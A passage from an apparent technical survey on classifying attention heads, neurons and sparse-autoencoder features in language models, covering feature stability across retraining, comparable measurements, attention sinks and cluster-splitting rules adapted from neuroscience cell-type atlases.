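But in May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. For them, a confirmed case would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Finding a unit spread over several heads doesn't necessarily meet this standard. For example, one unit that He and colleagues found performs induction only for the word "you", and draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both are induction heads in their own right, so a taxonomy can simply list them as two induction heads.

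### Dividing a head into parts

The simplest way to divide a head is by behaviour. Researchers group the token pairs it attends to, check that the groups also separate in its queries, keys and outputs, and label each group. The line-width head would have three entries. This works when a rule such as "the key is 1 and the query is the three-digit number after it" can determine which group a pair belongs to. It would not work for the answer-selection head.

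One could also label the QK and OV circuits separately, to record cases where a head resembles a known type in only one of them. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching on the vowel sound. Its OV circuit copies in the same way as an ordinary induction head's, but its QK circuit is different.

A more mathematical approach divides the matrices themselves. Singular value decomposition rewrites a head's QK matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which compares one direction at the attending position with one direction at the attended position:

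score(i, j) = Σ_m s_m (x_i · a_m)(b_m · x_j)

Here a_m and b_m are the two directions for piece m, and s_m is its strength. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reports evidence that a head uses only a few of these pieces at a time, so a researcher could label the pieces. The calculation needs no training and gives the same pieces each time, except where strengths are tied. But a piece may not correspond to a behaviour. For example, some heads detect whether two tokens are identical, and that comparison can't be reduced to a few directions.

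### Classifying learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's vectors from a limited set of ingredients. It takes a vector h from, say, the residual stream and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. There are many more features than dimensions, often 16,000 or more, but only a few are active at once. Researchers then name a feature by reading the text that activates it.

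Features can be useful even to someone who classifies whole heads. Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on the combined output of all heads in a layer, before the final matrix W_O. Each feature's direction then has one section per head, and the length of a section, divided by the total length of all sections, estimates that head's share of the feature. They used these shares to choose ten features for each head. This method also helped them find a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Head 5 performs induction after a single repeated token, while head 1 mostly does so only after two or more. On sequences of random tokens, head 1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the repeated part grew longer.

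Other methods learn units that include more of the computation. He and colleagues trained units that have their own attention patterns but each write in a single direction. They used about 6,000 per layer for Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few for each input and removing any combination of the others hardly changes the output. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads.

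Methods whose units each write in only one direction split an induction head into many units, because copying almost any token takes many directions. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each perform induction for one particular token, and He and colleagues list separate units for last names, abbreviations and Italian. Someone building a taxonomy would have to group these units again, and the groups may not be distinct. Jermyn and colleagues clustered features by the heads they relied on, expecting many small clusters for narrow behaviours and a few large ones for copying. Instead, cluster sizes formed a smooth continuum, regardless of the number of clusters they chose.

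### How many features recur after retraining

Autoencoders also start from random weights, so training one twice on the same network can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference by changing only the random seed and keeping the data and its order the same. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

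By this measure, two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine retrainings on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these still had clear meanings, so another autoencoder may not find a feature even if it is interpretable.

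Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features made little difference to the network's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same directions in each run, which suggests that the autoencoders were dividing a shared subspace differently. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

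Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written explanations of the resulting features could still score well, but very few of the features were stable. Recurrence is therefore a better test of a feature than a high explanation score.

How many features recur across training runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70m at each of three limits on how many features could be active at once. With a limit of 64, 64% of features matched in all three runs, compared with 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Measurements from a single run also predicted fairly well which features would recur. Features whose directions were close to those of many others were more likely to recur, the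 opposite of what the team had expected.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave almost as good a reconstruction, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Similar reconstruction quality is therefore poor evidence that two autoencoders have learned the same features.

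*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best case for treating features as real units. It argues that if a network builds its vectors from a fixed set of basic features, a small autoencoder should find the most common ones and a larger one should find those and more. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These results support a common core of features, but many features still depend on the researcher's choices.

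Using autoencoder features as the unit seriously complicates a taxonomy that covers several training runs. When a head has no counterpart in a second network, either the networks differ or the comparison has failed. When a feature has no counterpart, it's also possible that the second network has the feature but its autoencoder missed it. Researchers would have to retrain the autoencoder several times on each network to find out.

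### The case for counting whole components

The main objection to classifying heads and neurons, stated by Bushnaq and colleagues, is that these units don't always correspond to individual, interpretable computations. If most heads mix several computations, a taxonomy could put two heads in different categories only because they combine the same computations in different proportions.

Heads and neurons have the advantage that the architecture fixes them, so anyone can list and count them all. Every training run of GPT-2 small has the same number of heads, so "a tenth of the heads are induction heads" has a definite meaning, and nobody can leave out the ones that are hard to classify. Having every unit in the dataset also lets researchers revise the categories later. By contrast, researchers choose the number of features, so the share that are induction features would change with the size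 of the autoencoder. Many features may also never be used. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were active.

The heads' outputs add up exactly to the layer's output, so whole components also leave nothing out, while learned units only approximate that output. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces they had identified as necessary for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training.

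This is a good reason to use heads for a census, though it doesn't show that a head is the right unit for explaining how a behaviour works. The reason is weaker for neurons because, although they are just as easy to count, each polysemantic neuron depends on others to make its output usable.

### A rule for choosing

The table gives a default for each situation.

| What the measurements show | What to classify |
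|---|---|
| One behaviour, or several that the head treats alike | The whole head, with one label |
| Several behaviours, each with its own test | The whole head, with several labels |
| Several behaviours that distort one another's measurements | Parts of the head |
| A behaviour that no single component performs | Features |

The classification should start with whole heads and give a head several labels when it passes several tests that measure different things. This is enough for a census, or for a safety team that only needs to know which heads to monitor. The tests should include ordinary text as well as the task the category is named after.

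Researchers should split a head before classifying it if its behaviours would otherwise be averaged together. The line-width head looks back one token for a year but often much further for a line break, so its average distance describes neither. A written rule should assign token pairs to the parts. The resulting groups should separate in the head's own vectors and together account for most of its activity. Each part should keep the address of its head so that researchers can still count heads. If the vectors form one cloud, as in the answer-selection head, the head should stay whole.

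Features are the right unit to classify for behaviours that appear only in the joint output of several heads, and for most polysemantic neurons. A feature should enter the taxonomy only if it recurs when the autoencoder is retrained several times on the same network, and the settings and matching threshold should be recorded. The taxonomy should list features separately from heads, because a combined total would count the same computation twice.

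## Measuring components so that they can be compared

Biologists can compare cells from different animals because the animals share most of their genes, so a reading for one gene means much the same thing in each. Researchers can measure heads and neurons in several ways, but each leaves out different information.

| Measurement | What it captures | What it misses | Comparable across models? |
|---|---|---|---|
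| Attention patterns on fixed text | Where a head attends | What it copies, and whether that matters | Yes, if the tokenizers split the text in the same way |
| Neuron activations on fixed text | What a neuron responds to | What it adds to the residual stream | Only after rescaling |
| Weights alone | What a component could do with any input | Which inputs it actually receives | Only for quantities that don't depend on the stream's axes |
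| Direct effect on the predicted token | Which tokens a component makes more likely | Anything it does through later components | Yes, for the same text and vocabulary |
| Change under ablation | How much the model depends on the component | What the component does | Only relative to other components of the same model |

### Hand-made features of attention patterns

The attention pattern for a text of 256 tokens contains almost 33,000 weights, so researchers usually summarize it. Guan, Leng and colleagues, in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, did this in 2020 for the 384 heads of BERT-large, an older language model whose tokens can attend both backwards and forwards. They described each head by 21 numbers. For a text of L tokens, they divided the possible distances into 16 equal windows and computed the average attention that falls in each:

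F(w) = (1/L) Σ_s Σ_{t in window w} A(s, s ± t)

Here A(s, s ± t) is the weight that the token at position s gives to tokens t places away. The other five numbers measure attention to the token itself, commas, full stops and two markers that BERT adds to its input.

The team averaged these numbers over 1,000 question-answering samples and clustered the heads with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. "Diagonal" heads attended to nearby tokens, "vertical" heads to punctuation and markers, and "dense" heads to distant tokens. The fourth and largest cluster mixed the dense and vertical patterns. When the team refitted the clusters on random halves of the data, about 96% of heads stayed in the same cluster.

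But these features could not have produced a category of induction heads. The match an induction head depends on may be five tokens back in one text and 200 in another, so distance alone can't distinguish induction heads from other heads that attend to distant tokens.

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads in two models that predict missing amino acids in proteins, which often contain repeated segments. Its measurements included features that depend on content. For each head, it measured induction, attention at fixed distances, preference for particular amino acids, focus on the repeats, concentration of attention, attention to the ends of the sequence, and contribution to the prediction. In ESM-3, one of the two models, k-means clustering divided 149 heads into 99 that attend at fixed distances, 43 that prefer certain amino acids and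 7 induction heads.

These clusters are much easier to interpret than "dense" and "vertical". They match three behaviours that the team had already noticed in attention patterns, and the features included a direct measure of each. The clustering therefore shows that the behaviours mostly occur in different heads, but it is weak evidence that there are only three kinds of head. It also covered only the 149 of the model's 1,152 heads that consistently mattered for completing repeats, so the proportions don't describe the whole model.

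*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a project known as Attention Motifs, turns this approach into a general pipeline for several models at once:

1. Run the models on a varied set of prompts and save every head's attention patterns.
2. Compute a fixed list of hand-made features for each pattern.
3. Normalize the features and reduce them to a few combinations with PCA.
4. Treat each head as a cloud of points, one for each pattern, and compute the distance between every pair of clouds.
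5. Use the distances to place the heads on a map, where heads with similar patterns lie close together.

The fourth step improves on averaging. If a head attends to the previous token in prose but to opening brackets in code, its cloud has two separate clumps, which an average would hide.

The pipeline still depends on the feature list. PCA favours features that vary a lot across all patterns, and a behaviour found in only a few heads contributes little to that variation. Such a behaviour could be lost in the third step even if one of the features measures it perfectly. The map also cannot separate heads that attend to the same places but copy different things, because all the features come from attention patterns.

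### Learning the features from data

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to find the features. It treats attention patterns as greyscale images and trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

The patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The team gave the models Java files cut to 256 tokens and saved the patterns from a quarter of the heads in each layer for each file. They kept only patterns from correct predictions, because errors might come with abnormal patterns that would disrupt training. They divided each pattern into squares of 32 by 32 weights and hid half of them. Because a few tokens receive most of the attention, the team had to take the logarithm of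 every weight. An identical autoencoder trained on the raw weights failed to reconstruct the hidden squares properly. Training one autoencoder used 72 million patterns and took less than 100 GPU hours.

To see whether the features carry over between model sizes, the team trained a separate autoencoder for each of the three sizes and tested each autoencoder on all three. The table gives the reconstruction error in thousandths (lower is better).

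| Trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Switching autoencoders between the two smaller models raised the error by only 7% to 9%, but switches involving the 15B model raised it by 22% to 40%. Katzy and colleagues note that the differences are often within one standard deviation, and conclude that one autoencoder could serve for several models. That seems reasonable within the StarCoder2 family, but the "unseen" models were only other sizes of StarCoder2, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a model with a different tokenizer or one trained mainly on prose. A low error also shows only that similar images occur in both models, not that any particular head has a counterpart.

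The team next collected patterns for 11 tasks, with 10,000 inputs each, and used the autoencoder to turn every pattern into 512 numbers. Clustering all the patterns together would have taken too much compute, since the 15B model alone produced 211 million, so they clustered each head's patterns separately. This gives a list of the patterns each head produces, but not a set of head types, because clusters from different heads have no defined relation to each other. However, the 512 numbers mean the same thing for every head, so they could replace the hand-made features in the Attention Motifs pipeline.

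Katzy and colleagues found nested squares in some patterns, which they had not seen described before. The autoencoder put similar squares of different sizes into different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder learning whole images rather than combinations of smaller shapes. A learned feature list therefore also misses some similarities, and these are harder to anticipate than the gaps in a handwritten list.

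### Measuring weights without any text

Measurements based on weights avoid the choice of text altogether. A spectral method from 2026 describes each head by the singular values of its QK circuit, which are the strengths of the separate comparisons that the circuit makes. Computing them directly is slow. In Llama 3.1 405B, the product W_Qᵀ W_K has 16,384 rows and columns for every head. The method therefore decomposes the two matrices first:

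W_Qᵀ = U_Q Σ_Q V_Qᵀ and W_Kᵀ = U_K Σ_K V_Kᵀ

W_Qᵀ W_K = U_Q M U_Kᵀ, where M = Σ_Q V_Qᵀ V_K Σ_K

U_Q and U_K each have perpendicular columns of length one, so neither matrix affects the strengths. M has the same nonzero singular values as the full product but only 128 rows and columns.

The method squares each head's singular values, divides them by their average and sorts them into a 24-bar histogram. K-means then groups the histograms into six clusters. Both numbers were chosen to make the plots easier to read, so the six clusters are not evidence of six kinds of head. No one has linked the clusters to what their heads do. The proposed next step is to check whether some clusters contain heads that affect the output directly and others heads that gather information for later layers.

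Singular values are unusually easy to compare because they stay the same if one rotates the residual stream, or changes W_Q and cancels the change in W_K. Two models can therefore be compared without a shared text or tokenizer. But the method discards U_Q and U_K, which contain the directions the head compares, so a head that matches names and a head that matches digits could have identical singular values. The models it has covered (Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3) also encode position by rotating queries and keys according to their place in the text. The product W_Qᵀ W_K leaves out this rotation, so it gives the correct score only for a token attending to itself. A previous-token head may rely mainly on the rotation.

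Researchers can keep the directions if they express them in terms that both models share. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, used the vocabulary for this. If the columns of a matrix E are the vectors of all the tokens, then

Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K E

is a table of how strongly each token would attend to each other token, if the stream contained nothing but token vectors. Two models with the same tokenizer have tables with the same rows and columns. Using this kind of translation, Dar and colleagues found that each layer of one BERT model aligned well with the same-numbered layer of another trained from a different seed. The assumption about the stream is less realistic in later layers, where earlier heads have added information that has little to do with the token at that position.

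*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the sets of directions that heads' weight matrices span. Its measure recovered known connections between heads in the "John and Mary" circuit more clearly than earlier weight-based measures did. The measure suits comparisons within one model, because a direction in one model's residual stream has no fixed meaning in another's.

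### Classifying neurons by their weights

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights instead of one:

output at x = φ(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

Doubling w_in and halving w_out leaves the output unchanged but doubles every activation. Reversing the signs of both also leaves the output unchanged but flips the sign of every activation. The raw size and sign of an activation are therefore arbitrary, so a comparison between models should use the absolute value of the correlation between activations over the same text.

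The angles between a neuron's own weight vectors don't depend on scale. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses these angles to sort every feed-forward neuron in 12 models into six classes. Two vectors count as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Relation of w_in to w_out | w_gate related to w_out | w_gate unrelated to w_out |
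|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some. In the conditional classes, the gate checks for something else, so a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only if a verb is likely to come next. A proportional change neuron adds or subtracts the direction that its gate detects, by an amount that depends on w_in. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to either input.

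In all 12 models, conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, with a shift towards depletion at the end. The method classifies every neuron, whereas an earlier scheme cited by Gerstner and Schütze classified only 1% to 5%. But in Llama-3.2-3B, about 75% of neurons fell into the orthogonal output class. A natural class would cluster around zero similarity, but many of these neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below zero, which the 0.5 cutoff had divided.

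Angles are also an imperfect guide to meaning. Two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze found neurons like this, whose gate and input weights are nearly perpendicular but respond to the same concept. They also studied a depletion neuron for the word "again" that sometimes strengthens "again" when the model already weakly predicts it. The three similarities are worth recording for every neuron, but the class names should stay provisional until someone has looked at the neurons' activations.

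### Effects on the output and under ablation

To measure a head's direct effect, researchers multiply its output by the matrix that turns the final stream vector into token scores. *Head Pursuit* builds on this idea to rank heads by relevance to a concept, and reports that editing as few as 1% of heads can reliably suppress or strengthen the concept in the model's output. Measuring direct effect suits heads near the end of a network but can miss earlier ones. For example, a previous-token head may have almost no direct effect, even though induction depends on it.

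Ablation includes such indirect effects, and its results can differ sharply from what attention patterns suggest. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the correct next element is B. It describes "novelty" heads, which attend to the element that occurs once, and "repetition" heads, which attend to the ones that recur. Nearly 47% of heads matched the novelty profile. But when the researchers removed heads in order of how well they matched it, accuracy never fell more than 0.3 percentage points further than when they removed random heads, and it usually fell less.

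A taxonomy based on patterns alone could therefore have novelty heads as its largest category even if they matter little for the task. The two profiles were also strongly negatively correlated (−0.83) across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, so they look more like two ends of one scale than two separate types.

Ablating thousands of heads one at a time takes a lot of compute, but some approximations take less. Pinier and colleagues scored heads by patching, which means copying a head's output from intact prompts into scrambled ones and measuring how far the right answer recovers. A gradient-based estimate of these scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the full calculation, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same.

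### How the choice of text changes the result

The line-width and answer-selection heads showed that a head's behaviour on a narrow task can be a small part of what it does. Scores for whole categories have the same problem. Luger and colleagues computed the induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. It still identified heads that copy literally, but missed some that do something similar with meaning. Some heads in later layers match a word with its translation or opposite, or "aunt" with "uncle", but the score counts only exact token matches. Changing the text is not enough if the score measures too narrow a feature.

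Katzy and colleagues included random text as one of their 11 tasks to test its effect. Few of the usual patterns appeared on it and the nested squares were absent, so a researcher who used only random tokens would not have found them.

With ordinary inputs, broad groups seem to depend less on the choice of data than fine ones do. In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) clustered the heads of two image models using two collections of photographs. Heads in the last few layers stood out with both collections. But when the team divided the larger model's heads into three clusters, the third contained heads from the last three layers with one collection and heads from throughout the network with the other.

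The number of topics in the inputs also affects which heads appear active. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) clustered heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, by their contribution to the output. Heads in one large cluster contributed consistently across images, while heads in the other contributed only for certain content. Heads in the second cluster would look inactive if the inputs covered too few kinds of content.

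Researchers should measure every model on the same varied collection of text, including prose, code and repeated random tokens. They should also record a separate score for each kind of text, since an average would hide a head that is active on only one kind.

### Prompt length and the first token

A head with no preference gives each of n available positions a weight of 1/n. At the fourth token that is 0.25, which exceeds a cutoff of 0.2, so a fixed cutoff can inflate scores on short texts. For example, in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), sequences of identical tokens usually scored low on a test for strong attention to the first token, but they scored high when the repeated part was only 16 tokens long and the cutoff was 0.2. Long texts can bias scores downward. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), scores on such a test tended to fall as the text grew longer,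 especially with stricter cutoffs.

Windows that scale with the length of the text cause a different error. With Guan and colleagues' 16 windows, a head that always attends eight tokens back falls in the third window for a text of 64 tokens but in the first for a text of 320. Researchers should record distances in tokens or words, and attention weights as multiples of the weight each token would get from an even split. Entropy, a common measure of how widely attention is spread, has a maximum of log n when a head can attend to n tokens, so it can be divided by log n.

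The first token needs separate treatment because it often receives a lot of attention regardless of what it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to attend to some token.

If sinks stay in the data, they can dominate every distance between heads. Dropping them would lose useful information, since the share of attention on the sink shows how often a head is inactive. It is better to record the sink's share s_i at each token and rescale the other weights:

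A′_ij = A_ij / (1 − s_i)

When s_i is 0.99, this multiplies tiny weights by 100, so averages should give such tokens little influence. The sink also may not be the first token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that sinks were less concentrated at the first position in longer texts. It searched for the strongest sink among positions that enough later tokens could attend to.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excluded attention sinks for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and assigned the remaining attention to a list of operations. For the median head, the leading operation accounted for less than a quarter of that remaining attention. A dataset that kept only each head's highest score would therefore discard most of what a typical head does.

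### Differences that act like batch effects

In cell data, a batch effect is a difference caused by how a laboratory processed the samples, not by the cells themselves. If researchers ignore it, cells may cluster by laboratory instead of by type. Attention heads can cluster by model in the same way.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models that differ in small architectural choices. Attention entropy and sink strength both separated the models that used QK norm, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them, from those that didn't. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the share of heads with sinks fell sharply when training included only long contexts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that model depth and the way training texts are packed together also influence sinks.

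Even replicates can differ greatly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same architecture three times on the same data and schedule. The sink received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention, compared with about 1% under an even split. Someone who had trained only the first two might have attributed the gap to any other difference between them.

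A standard correction is to subtract a feature's mean within each model and divide by its standard deviation within that model. This assumes that the models contain the same mix of components. If one model has twice as many induction heads as another, the correction partly hides the difference that a census is meant to measure. It is safer to compare each score with a null baseline from the same model, such as the component's score on shuffled text. Researchers can then test whether a simple classifier can predict which model a head came from. If it can, they should identify the features that reveal the model before they trust any clusters.

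Two models' attention patterns for the same text can differ in size because their tokenizers may split a word into one token in one model and three in the other. Cutting the text to 256 tokens for each model would make the patterns cover different passages. Researchers can instead convert both patterns to tables of attention between words, by summing the attention that each word's tokens receive and averaging the attention that they give. This removes some behaviour, such as attention between parts of a word, so the word-level scores should supplement the token-level scores.

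In the smaller of the two image models that Książek and colleagues studied, PCA arranged the heads in a smooth path from the early layers to the late ones. Subtracting each layer's average would remove this trend, but it would also remove real differences, because what heads do changes with depth. It is better to cluster the heads without using layer numbers as features, then check whether the clusters merely reproduce the layers.

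### A minimum set of measurements

For attention heads, the following set covers where a head attends, what it copies and how it affects the output, at a modest cost.

| Measurement | How to make it comparable |
|---|---|
| Attention to the same token, the previous token, nearby tokens and distant tokens | Use fixed distances and exclude the sink |
| Attention to the sink | Record separately, as a multiple of an even split |
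| Entropy of the remaining attention | Divide by its maximum for that number of positions |
| Induction score on random tokens and on ordinary text | Subtract the null baseline from the same model |
| Copying score of the OV circuit | Compare with tokens absent from the text |
| Direct effect on the correct next token | Express relative to the model's other heads |
| Singular values of the QK and OV circuits | Divide by their average |

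The equivalent measurements for neurons are the similarities between input and output weights, the share of tokens on which the neuron is strongly active, its activations on the shared text, and the tokens that its output weights promote. Researchers should repeat the measurements for both heads and neurons on a second set of texts and at a second text length. If a feature's ranking of the components changes a lot, the feature is too unreliable to use for clustering.

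Ablation should be reserved for validation. Pomerants and colleagues included each head's contribution to the prediction among their clustering features, so a difference in contribution between their clusters is not independent evidence for those clusters. Guan and colleagues clustered heads only by where they attended, then removed them. Removing the roughly 98 diagonal heads reduced the model's accuracy on questions from 83% to 5%, while removing the roughly 100 dense heads reduced it only to 80%. The clustering features did not include accuracy, so the clusters could have failed this test, as the novelty heads largely did. The ablations should also use texts that were not used for clustering.

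## Clustering components and deciding when to split or merge

Grouping the components is easy once they have been measured. K-means, for example, returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the data contain no groups. Deciding which clusters to keep, split or merge is harder. Biologists have developed several rules for this, and most can be adapted to heads and neurons, but some of the rules also accept clusters that are only arbitrary slices of a continuum.

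### The procedure behind 133 cell types

Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, sorted 23,822 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex into 133 types. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the cells into very broad groups using well-known marker genes.
2. Within a group, select the genes that vary more than expected and compress them to at most 20 dimensions.
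3. Discard any dimension that closely tracks the quality of the samples or a known batch effect (a correlation above 0.7).
4. Cluster the cells, starting with twice as many clusters as dimensions.
5. Compare each cluster with its two nearest neighbours, and merge pairs that too few genes distinguish. Merge any cluster of fewer than four cells into its nearest neighbour.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 inside each remaining cluster until nothing divides further.
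7. Run the whole procedure 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the cells.
8. Build the final clusters from how often each pair of cells landed together.

Clustering again within each cluster matters because the genes that best separate the cells change. Across the whole dataset, the largest differences are between neurons and other cells, and these can hide the smaller differences between two types of inhibitory neuron. Selecting new genes within the inhibitory neurons makes the smaller differences visible.

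The merging in step 5 depends on a score that adds up the evidence from individual genes:

score = Σ_g min(20, −log₁₀ p_g)

Here p_g is the p-value for the difference in gene g between the two clusters, corrected for the number of genes tested. A gene counts only if its p-value is below 0.01 and its expression differs more than twofold. Its expression must also be nearly on or off, meaning that more than half the cells in one cluster express it and the share in the other cluster is more than 70% lower. Tasic and colleagues kept two clusters separate if the score exceeded 150. Since no gene can contribute more than 20, a split needs at least eight genes.

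Steps 7 and 8 reduce the influence of chance. Any two cells appear together in about 64 of the 100 subsets, and their co-clustering rate is the share of those runs in which they land in the same cluster. The rates form a table with a row and a column for every cell. Tasic and colleagues made one such table using principal components and another using groups of genes that vary together, then kept the lower of the two rates for each pair. They divided the combined table into clusters and merged clusters k and l if

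N_kl > max(N_kk, N_ll) − 0.25

where N_kl is the average rate between cells in k and cells in l, and N_kk is the average rate among cells within k. In other words, two clusters merge if their cells land together almost as often as cells from the same cluster do. The remaining clusters had to pass the gene score again. The team then moved each cell to the cluster it co-clustered with most, and removed clusters that seemed to come from damaged cells, pairs of cells captured together or batch effects.

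The count of 133 types still depends on the threshold. When the team reclustered one group of inhibitory neurons, a threshold of 80 produced more types and a threshold of 300 produced fewer. At 300, a type found only in the visual cortex merged with a neighbour.

### What would replace genes

For heads, the closest equivalent of a gene is a single measurement on one kind of text, such as the induction score on prose or attention to the previous token in code. Recording the minimum set separately for several kinds of text might give 30 to 50 such measurements. Tasic and colleagues detected about 9,500 genes in a typical cell, so the eight they required were a tiny fraction of the total. Requiring eight of 40 measurements would be much stricter, especially since some measurements overlap, such as attention to the previous token and attention to nearby tokens.

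The threshold of 150 can't be carried over either, because p-values depend on the number of cells. A difference that contributes 20 points with 1,000 cells would contribute fewer than 3 with 100. Small networks have few heads, so using the same threshold would merge almost everything.

The on/off criterion is easier to adapt. For each measurement, researchers can calculate the share of heads in each cluster that score clearly above their null baseline. A measurement separates two clusters if this share is more than half in one cluster and more than 70% lower in the other, for example 80% and 20%. A reasonable starting rule would be to require three such measurements for a split, including at least one of where the heads attend and one of what they copy. Researchers should then run the procedure on artificial data without groups and tighten the rule until it rarely produces a split.

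Clustering can still be useful on small datasets. In *Molecular correlates of muscle spindle and Golgi tendon organ afferents* (2021), Oliver, Florez-Paz and colleagues used the same software to cluster mouse neurons that sense muscle stretch and tension. They sequenced 480 neurons and kept about 200 after quality control, not many more than the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They expected two or three types from anatomy but found five main clusters, and set aside five smaller ones with fewer than 15 cells each. They linked two of the main clusters to known kinds of neuron by staining tissue for genes specific to each cluster. However, they detected over 6,000 genes per neuron, so they had far more information about each neuron than we would have about a head.

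Each of the 100 runs should use a new random sample of texts as well as leave out 20% of the heads. The cells in an atlas are a sample from a brain, but the heads in a network are the complete set. Leaving some out shows whether a cluster depends on a few members, but much of the uncertainty about a head's score comes from the choice of text.

### Classifiers and significance tests

Another way to judge a split is to test whether a classifier can reproduce it. In *Single cell RNA sequencing of human microglia uncovers a subset*, Olah, Menon and colleagues (2020) clustered 16,242 cells, nearly all of them microglia, the brain's immune cells. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on half the cells and had it predict the clusters of the other half. If its accuracy for a cluster fell below 75% in 20 repetitions, they merged that cluster with another. They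 did this for 44 combinations of settings, chose the one with the most surviving clusters, and subdivided those clusters in the same way. This produced 14 clusters, nine of them microglia.

The 75% rule is simple and would work for heads, but it doesn't come with an error rate. Choosing the settings that leave the most clusters also favours splitting. If the clusters differ in size, accuracy can be misleading. With 20 heads in one cluster and 80 in the other, a classifier that always guesses the larger cluster is right 80% of the time.

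Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024) addressed these problems in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*. Their method, CHOIR, first divides the cells into a tree whose lowest branches are clearly too fine. It then works upward, testing pairs of clusters and merging those that fail the test. For each pair, it draws equal numbers of cells from both clusters, trains a random forest on half of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. It repeats this 100 times with the real cluster labels and 100 times with shuffled labels. The clusters stay separate if accuracy is significantly higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

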